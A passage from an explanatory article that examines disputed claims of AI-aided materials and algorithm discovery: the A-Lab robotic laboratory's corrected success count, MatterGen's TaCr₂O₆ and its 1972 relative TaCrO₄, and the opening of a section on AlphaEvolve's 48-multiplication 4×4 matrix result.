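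The GNoME paper remains published. In an April 2026 article also titled *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin reported that *Nature* had since corrected the paper on A-Lab, the robotic laboratory that DeepMind had promoted alongside GNoME. Kurlin mentioned no correction to the GNoME paper.

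## A-Lab: a robot laboratory that read its own X-ray data

The obvious way to test a predicted crystal is to make it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* alongside the GNoME paper, described an attempt to automate that step at the A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Robots mix and heat powders, software interprets the X-ray patterns of the products, and the results determine the next experiment. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

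Robert Palgrave objected to the X-ray analysis soon after publication. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, joined him, and in 2024 their groups published a reanalysis that found no new materials. *Nature* corrected the paper in January 2026. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and its title ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

### From a database entry to a powder

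One of the targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron. Like the others, it came from the Materials Project, which labeled it "theoretical" because the ICSD contained no experimental structure for it. Szymanski and colleagues kept theoretical compounds within 10 meV per atom of the hull and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's stability data. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a database of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 were predicted to survive heating in air, and the team chose the ones with readily available ingredients.

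For each target, a machine-learning model searched 33,343 published procedures for similar compounds and adapted their ingredients. A second model predicted a temperature. The models produced four recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, each combining a source of calcium, an iron oxide and an ammonium phosphate at 1,100 °C.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the slurry and put it in a furnace for four hours. Another robot arm then ground the cooled product and carried it to the X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

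Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that all four samples came out glassy, probably because they had melted. The planning algorithm then lowered the temperature to 800 °C, and all four mixtures turned into Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄. According to the Materials Project's energies, converting these two compounds into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, which is very little to drive a reaction between solids. The algorithm therefore looked for ingredients that might avoid forming the two compounds.

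One new mixture, of CaO, Fe₃O₄ and (NH₄)₂HPO₄, reacted by a different route. At 800 °C its X-ray pattern had peaks that matched no known compound, and at 900 °C the mixture contained CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. Two units of that compound react with one of CaO to form three of the target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, releasing 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C the A-Lab's software estimated that the target made up 75% of the sample. The search ended there, after thirteen heatings, because the A-Lab was set to stop once the yield exceeded 50%.

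Most of the 36 successes in the corrected paper needed less planning, since 30 came from recipes adapted from the literature. But only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target.

### How the A-Lab identified its products

Each of these decisions relied on software to work out what was in the powder. The software first used a neural network to identify the crystals in an X-ray pattern. The team trained a separate version of the network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of the ICSD structures that share its elements. The software ran the network 100 times on each sample, with a random half of the connections switched off each time, and took the most frequent answer.

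The A-Lab had no measured pattern of the target, so the team simulated one from the DFT structure. DFT overestimates crystal volume by an average of 4.3%, which shifts every peak. A learned correction reduced the average volume error on test structures to 1.8%, or about 0.6% per unit-cell edge.

The second stage was Rietveld refinement, which fits a model of one or more crystals to the whole measured pattern. The computed intensity at each angle is a background plus the contributions of all nearby peaks from every crystal in the model. A scale factor for each crystal reflects how much of it is present. The software adjusts the model to minimize the sum of *w*(*m* − *c*)² over all angles, where *m* is the measured intensity at an angle, *c* is the computed intensity and *w* is a weight that reflects measurement noise. Dividing this sum by the sum of *wm*² and taking the square root gives *R*wp,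 the usual measure of misfit, which is zero for a perfect fit.

Refinement only adjusts the crystals someone has put into the model, so an analyst must still try the known compounds. *R*wp is also a poor guide to which errors matter. Leeman and colleagues note that a peak missing from the model can raise the misfit as much as a slightly wrong peak shape. The wrong shape is usually harmless, but the missing peak may mean the whole model is wrong.

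The A-Lab automated the refinement with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program tried actions and received rewards for lowering *R*wp and penalties for taking too many steps without improvement. According to Szymanski and colleagues, it was trained on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab's targets spanned 33 elements, and many came out of the furnace as mixtures, so this preparation was narrow.

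When the automated fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern themselves with a disordered version of the target. They counted the result as a success if the basic structure and overall composition stayed the same.

### The reanalysis

Leeman and colleagues worked from the published plots because they did not have the raw measurements. Their software had trouble tracing the measured points, so they traced the fitted curve and the difference curve below it, then added the two. They ran their own refinements on the result in GSAS-II, the program the A-Lab used, with known compounds from the ICSD as candidates. They accept that the reconstructed data is worse than the original and that others could improve on their fits. They refitted only some of the patterns, and for many of the rest they list known compounds that match the main peaks.

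Leeman and colleagues examined the 41 products that the A-Lab had reported and two more that needed extra work by hand. In seven of these 43, the target made up less than half of the sample by the A-Lab's own estimate. They set those seven aside as partial successes and counted errors in the other 36, some of which had more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
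| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already in the ICSD | 3 |

The sample meant to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆ has the first three errors. The A-Lab's fit left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, namely BaSnO₃ (44% by weight), BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ (21%) and two leftover ingredients. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ is the disordered version of the target, but even if it counted as the target, 21% is well short of the A-Lab's 50% threshold.

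The third error, the same disorder problem that chemists had found in GNoME's list, affects two thirds of the 36. Five of the targets were ordered versions of compounds that Spanish chemists reported in the 1980s. All five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that dates back to ancient Egypt.

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none of the four errors. Leeman and colleagues agreed that the A-Lab had made it convincingly, but mineralogists had described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a 2023 paper that came out after Szymanski and colleagues submitted theirs. The A-Lab selected the compound by calculation and made it without a published recipe, so its existence in nature is decent evidence for the method, even though the A-Lab wasn't the first to discover it.

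Leeman and colleagues were willing to count two more compounds, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, as successes despite poor fits, because both were already known to exist. That gives 3 successes in 58, or 5%, and no new materials.

### Mg₃NiO₄ with and without order

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how an X-ray pattern can reveal disorder. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the same structure as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in all three directions. The Materials Project predicts an ordered Mg₃NiO₄ whose repeating unit is a cube with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centers of the faces. In the disordered version, each metal site has a three-quarters chance of holding magnesium and a one-quarter chance of holding nickel.

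In the ordered crystal, two kinds of layer alternate parallel to one face of the cube, spaced half a cube apart. Per cube, one layer contains one nickel and one magnesium atom, and the other contains two magnesium atoms. Each also contains two oxygen atoms. This alternation can produce a peak, called the 100 peak, at the angle where X-rays from neighboring layers are exactly out of step. Scattering from the atoms the layers have in common cancels, so the peak comes only from the difference between the layers.

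An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. The nickel ion has 26, and the magnesium and oxygen ions have 10 each. The first layer contributes 26 + 10 + 20 = 56 and the second 10 + 10 + 20 = 40, a difference of 16. In the disordered crystal, the average metal site has 14 electrons, so each layer contributes 48 and the peak vanishes.

In the strongest peak, all the layers scatter in step, which gives 56 + 40 = 96. Intensity varies with the square of these numbers, so before geometric factors are included, the 100 peak is (16/96)², or about 3%, as intense as the strongest. Those factors favor low angles and raise the ratio to more than a tenth, so the 100 peak should be easy to see. The cube's edge is 4.203 ångströms, which puts the 100 peak at 21.1° for X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms.

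The measured pattern has no peak there. The structure file the A-Lab team supplied with the paper is also disordered, unlike the prediction. But the composition seems right. The unit cell edge is 4.214 ångströms in pure MgO and 4.172 in pure NiO, so a mixture with one quarter nickel should fall a quarter of the way from the first to the second, at 4.203. So the researchers had made a familiar mixture of two oxides. The supplement to the corrected paper cites a 1992 study of the same series.

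The metals should also be disordered at the furnace temperature. Forming ordered Mg₃NiO₄ from the two oxides releases a computed energy of only 11 meV per atom. By the mixing entropy formula given earlier, arranging the metals at random lowers the free energy by up to 31 meV per atom at 1,000 °C. The random mixture should therefore be more stable than the ordered compound unless the mixture's energy is at least 20 meV per atom above that of the separate oxides.

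The A-Lab's software had not counted Mg₃NiO₄ as a success. In its records, MgO and NiO react to form MgNiO₂, a known disordered compound. Researchers reground the sample by hand, heated it again and then reported Mg₃NiO₄.

X-ray data cannot show whether the tin and antimony in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a relative of Naples yellow, are ordered. Their ions, Sn⁴⁺ and Sb⁵⁺, have 46 electrons each, so the computed X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions are nearly identical.

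| Target | Metals in question | Sign of the predicted order | A-Lab's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Mg, Ni | Extra peak at 21.1° | No such peak |
| Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ | Mg, Ni | Peak at 18.4° has 59% of the strongest peak's intensity, instead of 33% | Much weaker than the ordered model requires |
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | Ni, Sb | Very strong peak at 17.9° | Matches the disordered version |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | Mg, Cu | Extra peak at 9.3° | Not measured, since the scan began at 10° |
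| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | Cr, Fe | Minimal differences | Cannot decide |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Sn, Sb | Almost none | Cannot decide |

The finding that two thirds of the successes were disordered therefore combines two kinds of evidence. For the first three compounds in the table, the measured pattern contradicts the predicted order. For the last three, the pattern neither supports nor contradicts it, and Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because nothing in the data requires a new one. I think that is a reasonable rule for judging a discovery claim, but it does not prove that those samples were disordered. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that more careful measurements might reveal order in some cases, and that other recipes might produce the ordered crystals.

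### Replies from Berkeley

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He posted further data that he said confirmed the compounds (Chemistry World, 2024). He also wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", and explained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analyst.

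This would be a good defense if the A-Lab paper were only about robotics, but it also reported a success rate, which is reliable only if the refinements behind it are. Ceder's group also argued, in a passage Leeman and colleagues quote, that the system is a fast way to prove that a substance can be made, after which chemists can improve the synthesis. Leeman and colleagues replied that the data did not prove even this, because in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data could be read as showing that the predicted material had not formed.

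The group also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. The critics thought this made the words "novel materials" in the title and abstract highly misleading.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was in neither group, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and worthy of a high-level publication. But she agreed with Palgrave about the results. She said many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical because the A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound with some atoms substituted. Ceder's laboratory did not respond to the magazine in time for its article.

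### The correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* on January 19, 2026. They wrote that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's original title included the phrase "novel materials", so the misinterpretation is understandable.

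The team had also refined all the patterns again by hand, and reviewers had assessed this work. The team confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It dropped a separate compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data, a problem that came up again with MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator.

The number 36 appears on both sides of the dispute, but it refers to different sets of compounds.

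| Count | What it includes | Share of targets |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Successes that the A-Lab originally reported | 71% of 58 |
| 43 | The 41, plus Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which needed work by hand | 74% of 58 |
| 36, in Leeman and colleagues | The 43, minus seven partial successes | 62% of 58 |
| 40 | The 41, minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | 70% of 57 |
| 36, in the correction | The 40, minus four inconclusive cases | 63% of 57 |
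| 38 | The corrected 36, plus the two made by hand | 67% of 57 |

Leeman and colleagues also cite a success rate of 78% for the 43 compounds. This matches 43 of 55 targets, a count that excludes three whose computed stability was probably wrong. The corrected paper makes the same adjustment when it gives 38 of 54, or 70%, as the rate possible with better calculations.

The corrected 63% still includes some partial successes. In the original analysis, seven of the 40 compounds counted as successes made up less than half of their samples. Only four of the 40 dropped out as inconclusive, so at least three of those seven remain. If success required the target to be the main product, the original estimates would give between 29 and 33 successes, or 51–58%.

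In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty and part of the point about identification. They now say that the automated analysis may not conclusively identify mixtures, though they consider it generally reliable for the main component. They also acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products.

The corrected A-Lab paper counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partially disordered version forms, on the grounds that databases list ordered structures because DFT needs them. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this argument. Order affects a material's magnetic and electrical behavior, so in their view making a disordered crystal does not fulfill a prediction of an ordered one.

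This difference in definition explains much of the gap between 36 successes and three. Szymanski and colleagues report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. If a disordered version counts as the target, their result is often compatible with the critics' claim that the sample contained a known disordered compound. For most of the 24 compounds with the third error, the two groups may agree about what the sample contained but disagree about whether it counts as the target.

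The two sides disagree more directly about another eight compounds, such as KBaPrWO₆ and Na₇Mg₇Fe₅(PO₄)₁₂. For these, Leeman and colleagues object mainly that the original fit was too poor to identify anything. The new manual fits address that objection, and the critics do not seem to have published a response to them.

Leeman and colleagues' request for chemical analysis also remains largely unmet. They wanted it because X-ray patterns give only indirect evidence of which elements a crystal contains. The corrected paper instead estimates the composition of suspected mixed crystals from the size of their repeating units, as in the calculation for Mg₃NiO₄. It recommends electron microscopy and mass spectrometry for future laboratories.

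Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Leeman and colleagues had warned that such a laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people still have to analyze the samples. The robots' work for the original paper took 17 days, but the count based on human analysis appeared more than two years after that paper.

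### How many of the products were new to science

The supplement to the corrected paper lists earlier reports of each target or of something closely related to it. Combining that list with the A-Lab's results suggests that the laboratory succeeded mostly with targets that had such reports.

| | Targets | Made, inconclusive or made by hand | Not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related compound | 44 | 38 (86%) | 6 |
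| No earlier report found | 13 | 4 (31%) | 9 |

This is not surprising, since chemists have already reported many of the compounds that form easily. But it means the overall success rate is a poor forecast for compounds that nobody has made. The table may even overstate the A-Lab's success, because the middle column includes the four inconclusive cases and the two products that needed work by hand.

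The list also suggests how the original screening missed so many known compounds. Chemists often report a mixed crystal as one member of a series. MgNi(PO₃)₄ appears in a 1991 paper as Ni₂₋ₓMgₓP₄O₁₂ with *x* = 1, which a search for the target's formula can easily miss. MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ was in the literature as Mg₀.₅Ti₂(PO₄)₃, the same composition divided by two. Leeman and colleagues trace MnAgO₂ to 2021, but it already appears in a 2007 paper as AgMnO₂.

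That leaves four products with no earlier report: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues found serious problems with all of these, the best remaining candidates for new materials. They judged the fits for the last three too poor to count as evidence. The two tungsten compounds would also need potassium and barium to alternate in a way that Leeman and colleagues had never seen in this family of crystals. The predicted X-ray pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound without calcium. Measuring the crystal's calcium content would help distinguish the two.

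## MatterGen: a "new" compound found in the training data

While GNoME mostly altered known crystals, Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals from random noise and can aim for a chosen property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, published in *Nature*. As a proof of concept, they had one of its crystals, TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory and reported a stiffness within 20% of the target. Juelsholt (2026), a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, argued in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the product was a compound known since the early 1970s and that MatterGen's training data contained versions of it.

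### From noise to a crystal

MatterGen is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It was trained on 607,683 computed crystals, each with at most 20 atoms in the repeating unit. The training program damages each crystal step by step by replacing more and more of the elements with a blank label, moving the atoms by growing random amounts, and distorting the repeating unit toward a random box of average density. The network learns to undo this damage. To generate a crystal, the program starts with unlabeled atoms scattered in a random box and applies the network in 1,000 small steps.

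To generate crystals with a chosen property, the team trained the network further on crystals labeled with that property. For stiffness they had only about 5,000 labels, all calculated with DFT. During generation, the program calculates the network's next step both with and without the target, and exaggerates the difference.

### The stable, unique and novel score

Zeni and colleagues rate a generator by the share of its output that is stable, unique and novel. *Stable* means that a structure's energy is within 100 meV per atom of a hull computed from 850,384 ordered structures. *Unique* means that it matches nothing else the generator produced. *Novel* means that it matches nothing in a reference set of those ordered structures and 117,652 disordered ones from the ICSD.

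MatterGen scores 39% with a generous stability cutoff of 100 meV above the hull, but only 1.7% with the cutoff at zero. About 75% of its structures meet the generous cutoff, and only 3% are below the hull. New structures also fail the stability test more often than known ones. About 61% of the output is novel, which implies that roughly 63% of the novel structures count as stable under the generous cutoff, compared with over 90% of the rest.

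Whether a material counts as new depends on a structure-matching program. The usual program can treat two ordered versions of one disordered crystal as different materials, which is the error that inflated GNoME's list. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* describes a replacement. If two ordered structures do not match, the new program looks for elements that could substitute for each other, which requires that their electronegativities (how strongly their atoms attract electrons) differ by no more than 1 and their radii by less than 30% of the average. It then treats the sites those elements occupy as a mixture of them and compares the structures again. It also compares each candidate directly with the disordered ICSD entries.

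| Measure | Usual matcher | Disorder-aware matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, among 1 million structures | 68% | 61% |
| Unique, among 1 million structures | 86% | 80% |
| Stable, unique and novel | 44% | 39% |
| Stable, unique and novel candidates in a search for magnets | 248 | 59 |

The new program can still miss related crystals if their compositions differ. It compares two ordered structures only if their formulas are identical, and an ordered structure with a disordered one only if the proportion of each element agrees to within 10%. The supplement calls it an open question whether crystals with different proportions of interchangeable elements are different materials, but counts them as different. A single family of mixed crystals can therefore include many materials that are counted as "novel".

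The team tested the program on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered crystals, and it made no mistakes. But they had generated each ordered version from its disordered parent, so the test did not check whether the program could recognize a neighboring composition.

### Making TaCr₂O₆

The team generated 32,768 candidates, 8,192 for each of four stiffness targets, and kept the 7,919 that contained oxygen. A machine-learning model predicted that 2,196 of these were within 50 meV per atom of the hull, and 551 of those were unique and novel. Checks on the crystals' vibrations left 119. DFT calculations put 75 of those within 30 meV of the hull, and experts chose four of the 75 to make.

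Three attempts failed. Cr₂MoO₆ and LaMoO₄ gave no X-ray peaks, and both lost molybdenum at a higher temperature. The attempt at Mn₃NiO₆ gave a pattern much like that of a known oxide, Mn₂NiO₄.

To make TaCr₂O₆, the chemists milled chromium metal with tantalum oxide, using two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. They heated the mixture in air at 1,200 °C, pressed it into pellets and heated those at 1,500 °C for 36 hours. MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, 24 meV per atom above the hull, whose repeating unit was a stack of three units of rutile, a common crystal structure. The product had the plain rutile structure, with tantalum and chromium mixed at random. Zeni and colleagues reported that it was about 98% disordered TaCr₂O₆ and 2% Cr₂O₃.

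### The compound from 1972

Juelsholt identifies the product as Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, also written TaCrO₄, which French chemists reported in 1971. A Soviet group published its structure in 1972. The repeating units are nearly the same size, 4.640 by 3.036 ångströms in the MatterGen paper and 4.638 by 3.018 in the 1972 paper. If one structure is rotated by a quarter turn, its atoms coincide with the other's to within measurement error.

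Tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of rutile oxides, in which tantalum makes up from 0% (pure CrO₂) to about 65% of the metal atoms. TaCr₂O₆, at 33%, and TaCrO₄, at 50%, both belong to this series. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, but argues that a new composition in a known series matters only if it has much better properties.

The disordered TaCrO₄ from 1972 was in the reference set used to check novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of TaCrO₄. So MatterGen had been trained on a compound closely related to its prediction, though not on the predicted formula.

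Juelsholt partly blames the failure to spot the relative on the many ways of choosing a crystal's repeating unit, but the 10% rule seems a better explanation. Tantalum and chromium easily pass the program's test for interchangeable elements, but TaCr₂O₆ has a third less tantalum per metal atom than TaCrO₄, so the program would have ruled out a match before comparing the geometry.

### Two readings of one X-ray pattern

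Juelsholt refitted the X-ray data that the MatterGen team had released, starting from the 1972 structure and letting the metal proportions vary. The fit gave Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with the proportions uncertain by 0.02, and 10% Cr₂O₃ by weight. Its χ², a measure of misfit for which 1 is ideal, was 1.5, compared with 3.6 for the original fit. By this reading, the laboratory had not made TaCr₂O₆, even in disordered form.

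The original fit also set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks at high angles, so a fit that omits it can match the weaker peaks by including too little of the heavier metal. Juelsholt attributes the difference in composition to this error and thinks the referees should have caught it.

However, the test in Juelsholt's *Supporting Information* (2026) suggests that vibration has little effect on the tantalum share. Fixing the vibration parameter at values from 0.1 to 1.5 moved the share only from 0.41 to 0.44, so setting it to zero probably would not lower the share to 0.33. According to the MatterGen supplement, the team built the disordered model by assigning 67% chromium and 33% tantalum to each metal site. They may have kept those values. They also tried several alternative compounds, but tested TaCrO₄ only in a non-rutile crystal structure.

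The amounts of the starting ingredients allow a rough check of these figures. If the main product was 43% tantalum, it used about 1.3 of the two chromium atoms available per tantalum. The rest would have formed Cr₂O₃, making up 14% of the sample by weight. A 10% Cr₂O₃ residue corresponds to a product with 40% tantalum, and a 2% residue to one with about 35%. Each side's tantalum figure is therefore roughly consistent with its own residue figure, assuming that little chromium evaporated. Juelsholt had to guess a correction for the X-ray instrument. He acknowledges that the new composition may also be wrong and recommends measuring the sample again.

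### Counting the charges

In an oxide like this, the metals' positive charges should balance the oxygen, which carries −2 per atom. Tantalum is normally +5 and chromium +3. In TaCrO₄ they add up to 8, which balances four oxygens. In TaCr₂O₆ they add up to 5 + 6 = 11, one short of the 12 needed to balance six oxygens. Tantalum has only five outer electrons to lose, so it cannot supply the missing charge, and half of the chromium would have to be +4.

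For a tantalum share *x*, the average chromium charge must be (4 − 5*x*)/(1 − *x*).

| Composition | Tantalum share | Average chromium charge | Chromium at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCrO₄ | 0.50 | 3.00 | None |
| Juelsholt's fit | 0.43 | 3.25 | About a quarter |
| TaCr₂O₆ | 0.33 | 3.50 | Half |

A referee raised this problem before publication, according to the peer-review file for *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. The team responded by measuring the energies of electrons that X-rays knocked out of the sample, which indicate the charges of its ions. They found tantalum at +5 and chromium at both +3 and +4, and took this as support for TaCr₂O₆. The referee replied that +4 chromium is not very common, and the team pointed out that CrO₂, which contains it, is a well-known rutile compound.

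Juelsholt does not add up the charges, but the fitted composition also requires some +4 chromium, so finding that ion does not show which composition is right. The ratio of +4 to +3 chromium might, but the team published the measured spectra without stating that ratio.

The heating conditions favor a composition closer to TaCrO₄. CrO₂ breaks down into Cr₂O₃ and oxygen when heated in air, at temperatures far below 1,500 °C. The corresponding reaction here would be 4 TaCr₂O₆ → 4 TaCrO₄ + 2 Cr₂O₃ + O₂. A partial reaction would leave a product with a composition between TaCr₂O₆ and TaCrO₄, along with some Cr₂O₃, as in Juelsholt's fit.

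The Materials Project may be right to list rutile-type Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, although Juelsholt says in a side remark that it is wrong. *Structure and magnetism in CrTa2O6* reports neutron measurements on a compound of that formula and describes it as a rutile variant with +2 chromium. The charges balance, since two Ta⁵⁺ ions and one Cr²⁺ ion total +12 and six O²⁻ ions total −12.

### What the referees asked

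The first version of the paper included no laboratory synthesis and counted a structure as novel if it was absent from the reference set. One referee cited Leeman and colleagues' critique of the A-Lab and called this definition "certainly not enough". The authors then wrote the disorder-aware matcher, added the disordered ICSD crystals and arranged the synthesis, and the referee supported publication.

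The referee who asked about charges also noticed that chemists had already made Cr₂MoO₆, one of the other three targets, at high pressure in 1978. The authors replied that the ICSD did not list it. A compound already in the literature had therefore passed both the novelty filter and the selection by experts. According to the peer-review file, no referee asked whether TaCr₂O₆ was also known or closely related to a known compound.

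Zeni and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Juelsholt, who did not contact them before publication. Their paper had no correction notice in June 2026. The closest they come to a reply is their stated rule that different proportions of elements make different materials. By that rule, TaCr₂O₆ is new. This would defend the prediction, but it would not show that the laboratory made the predicted composition.

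### Stiffness and the overall success rate

The claim about the compound's properties is separate from the claim that it was new. The team had asked for a bulk modulus *K*, or resistance to uniform compression, of 200 gigapascals (GPa). DFT gave 222 GPa for the predicted crystal. They pressed a diamond tip into the sample at four places to measure a related quantity, Young's modulus *Y*, and converted it using *K* = *Y*/[3(1 − 2*ν*)], where *ν*, Poisson's ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. They took *ν* = 0.30 from DFT rather than measuring it.

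The four results were 141, 154, 167 and 169 GPa. Zeni and colleagues used the highest, reasoning that gaps in the pressed powder make it seem softer. That value is 16% below the target, while the average, 158 GPa, is 21% below. The conversion adds more uncertainty, since the highest reading would give 135 GPa if *ν* were 0.25 and 198 GPa if it were 0.33. The result is compatible with the target but is a weak test of the model, particularly because the sample's composition is disputed.

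Juelsholt adds that TaCrO₄ has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa and argues that MatterGen should have proposed it instead because it is harder. This argument is less convincing because the team had asked for a value near 200 GPa, not the highest possible one, and their novelty filter would have removed TaCrO₄ if MatterGen had generated it. The 12 GPa gap is also smaller than the spread among the four measurements. But the figure suggests that a chemist who knew about TaCrO₄ could have made a good guess at the stiffness of TaCr₂O₆.

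There is better evidence that MatterGen can generate crystals to match a target property. Among the 32,768 candidates, the team found 101 known crystals that were not in the training data. They calculated the stiffness of 95 of these, and on average it differed from the target by 23 GPa. These are DFT values, so they show that the model can match a computed target.

MatterGen can also propose crystals that chemists can make. In 10 million attempts, it reproduced about 2,200 of 6,126 ordered experimental structures withheld from training. Like GNoME's matches, these do not give a success rate for new compounds.

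One disputed compound cannot show how many of MatterGen's other "novel" structures are already known. Juelsholt looked through MatterGen's public predictions and found no other known compounds except some iron-based oxides, which the MatterGen team had already described as probably disordered. But every sufficiently different composition in a known series counts as novel in the 39% score, and Juelsholt did not recalculate the score under a stricter rule.

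## AlphaEvolve: mathematical constructions scored by a program

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and a scoring program selects the best ones. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Anyone can check this algorithm with a short program, whereas chemists had to argue about what A-Lab and MatterGen had made. Critics questioned whether 48 was a record and whether the result mattered.

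### How the search works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the loop that the graph puzzle illustrated earlier. The user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve then scores the edited program and adds it to the database with its score. The first version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.

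In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program searches for a good object instead of producing one directly. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it gets the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for matrix multiplication algorithms by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes took 15 mutations and affected the optimizer, the starting values and the error measure.

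### Why the answer is easy to check

A fast multiplication algorithm of this kind is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix, *A*, by a weighted sum of entries of the second, *B*. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2×2 matrices needs seven products instead of the usual eight. Two of them are *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂. Adding them cancels the *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ terms and leaves *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the top right entry of the answer.

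When *A* and *B* are 4×4 matrices, *A*, *B* and the answer each have 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose one entry from each. For every combination, a checker adds up the contributions of all the algorithm's products. The total must be 1 in the 64 cases where the *A* entry times the *B* entry is a term in the answer entry, and 0 in the other 4,032. If all 4,096 totals are correct, the algorithm works for every pair of 4×4 matrices. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which invites solvers to find a 47-product algorithm, requires exact numbers for this check and rejects decimals.

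These equations don't test whether an algorithm is new. Researchers in this field have a catalog, at the University of Lille, of the best known algorithms for each matrix size, whereas the chemists had no such catalog. But the record still depends on which algorithms are included in the comparison.

### Methods that already needed 48 or fewer

Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices when each matrix is treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, because it computes seven products of blocks and each takes seven multiplications. Novikov and colleagues described 48 multiplications as the first improvement in 56 years "over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

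A week after the announcement, a post titled *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* on a forum for the algebra software Maple pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 for numbers that can be divided by 2, and Rosowski (2019) removed the need for division.

Winograd's trick rewrites a sum of two products:

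*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

If the *a*'s are 2 and 3 and the *b*'s are 5 and 7, the left side is 10 + 21 = 31 and the right side is 9 × 8 − 6 − 35 = 31. The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on the row of *A* and *b*₁*b*₂ only on the column of *B*, so each can be computed once and reused. For 4×4 matrices, the rows take 8 multiplications, the columns take 8, and the 16 entries of the answer take 2 each, for a total of 48.

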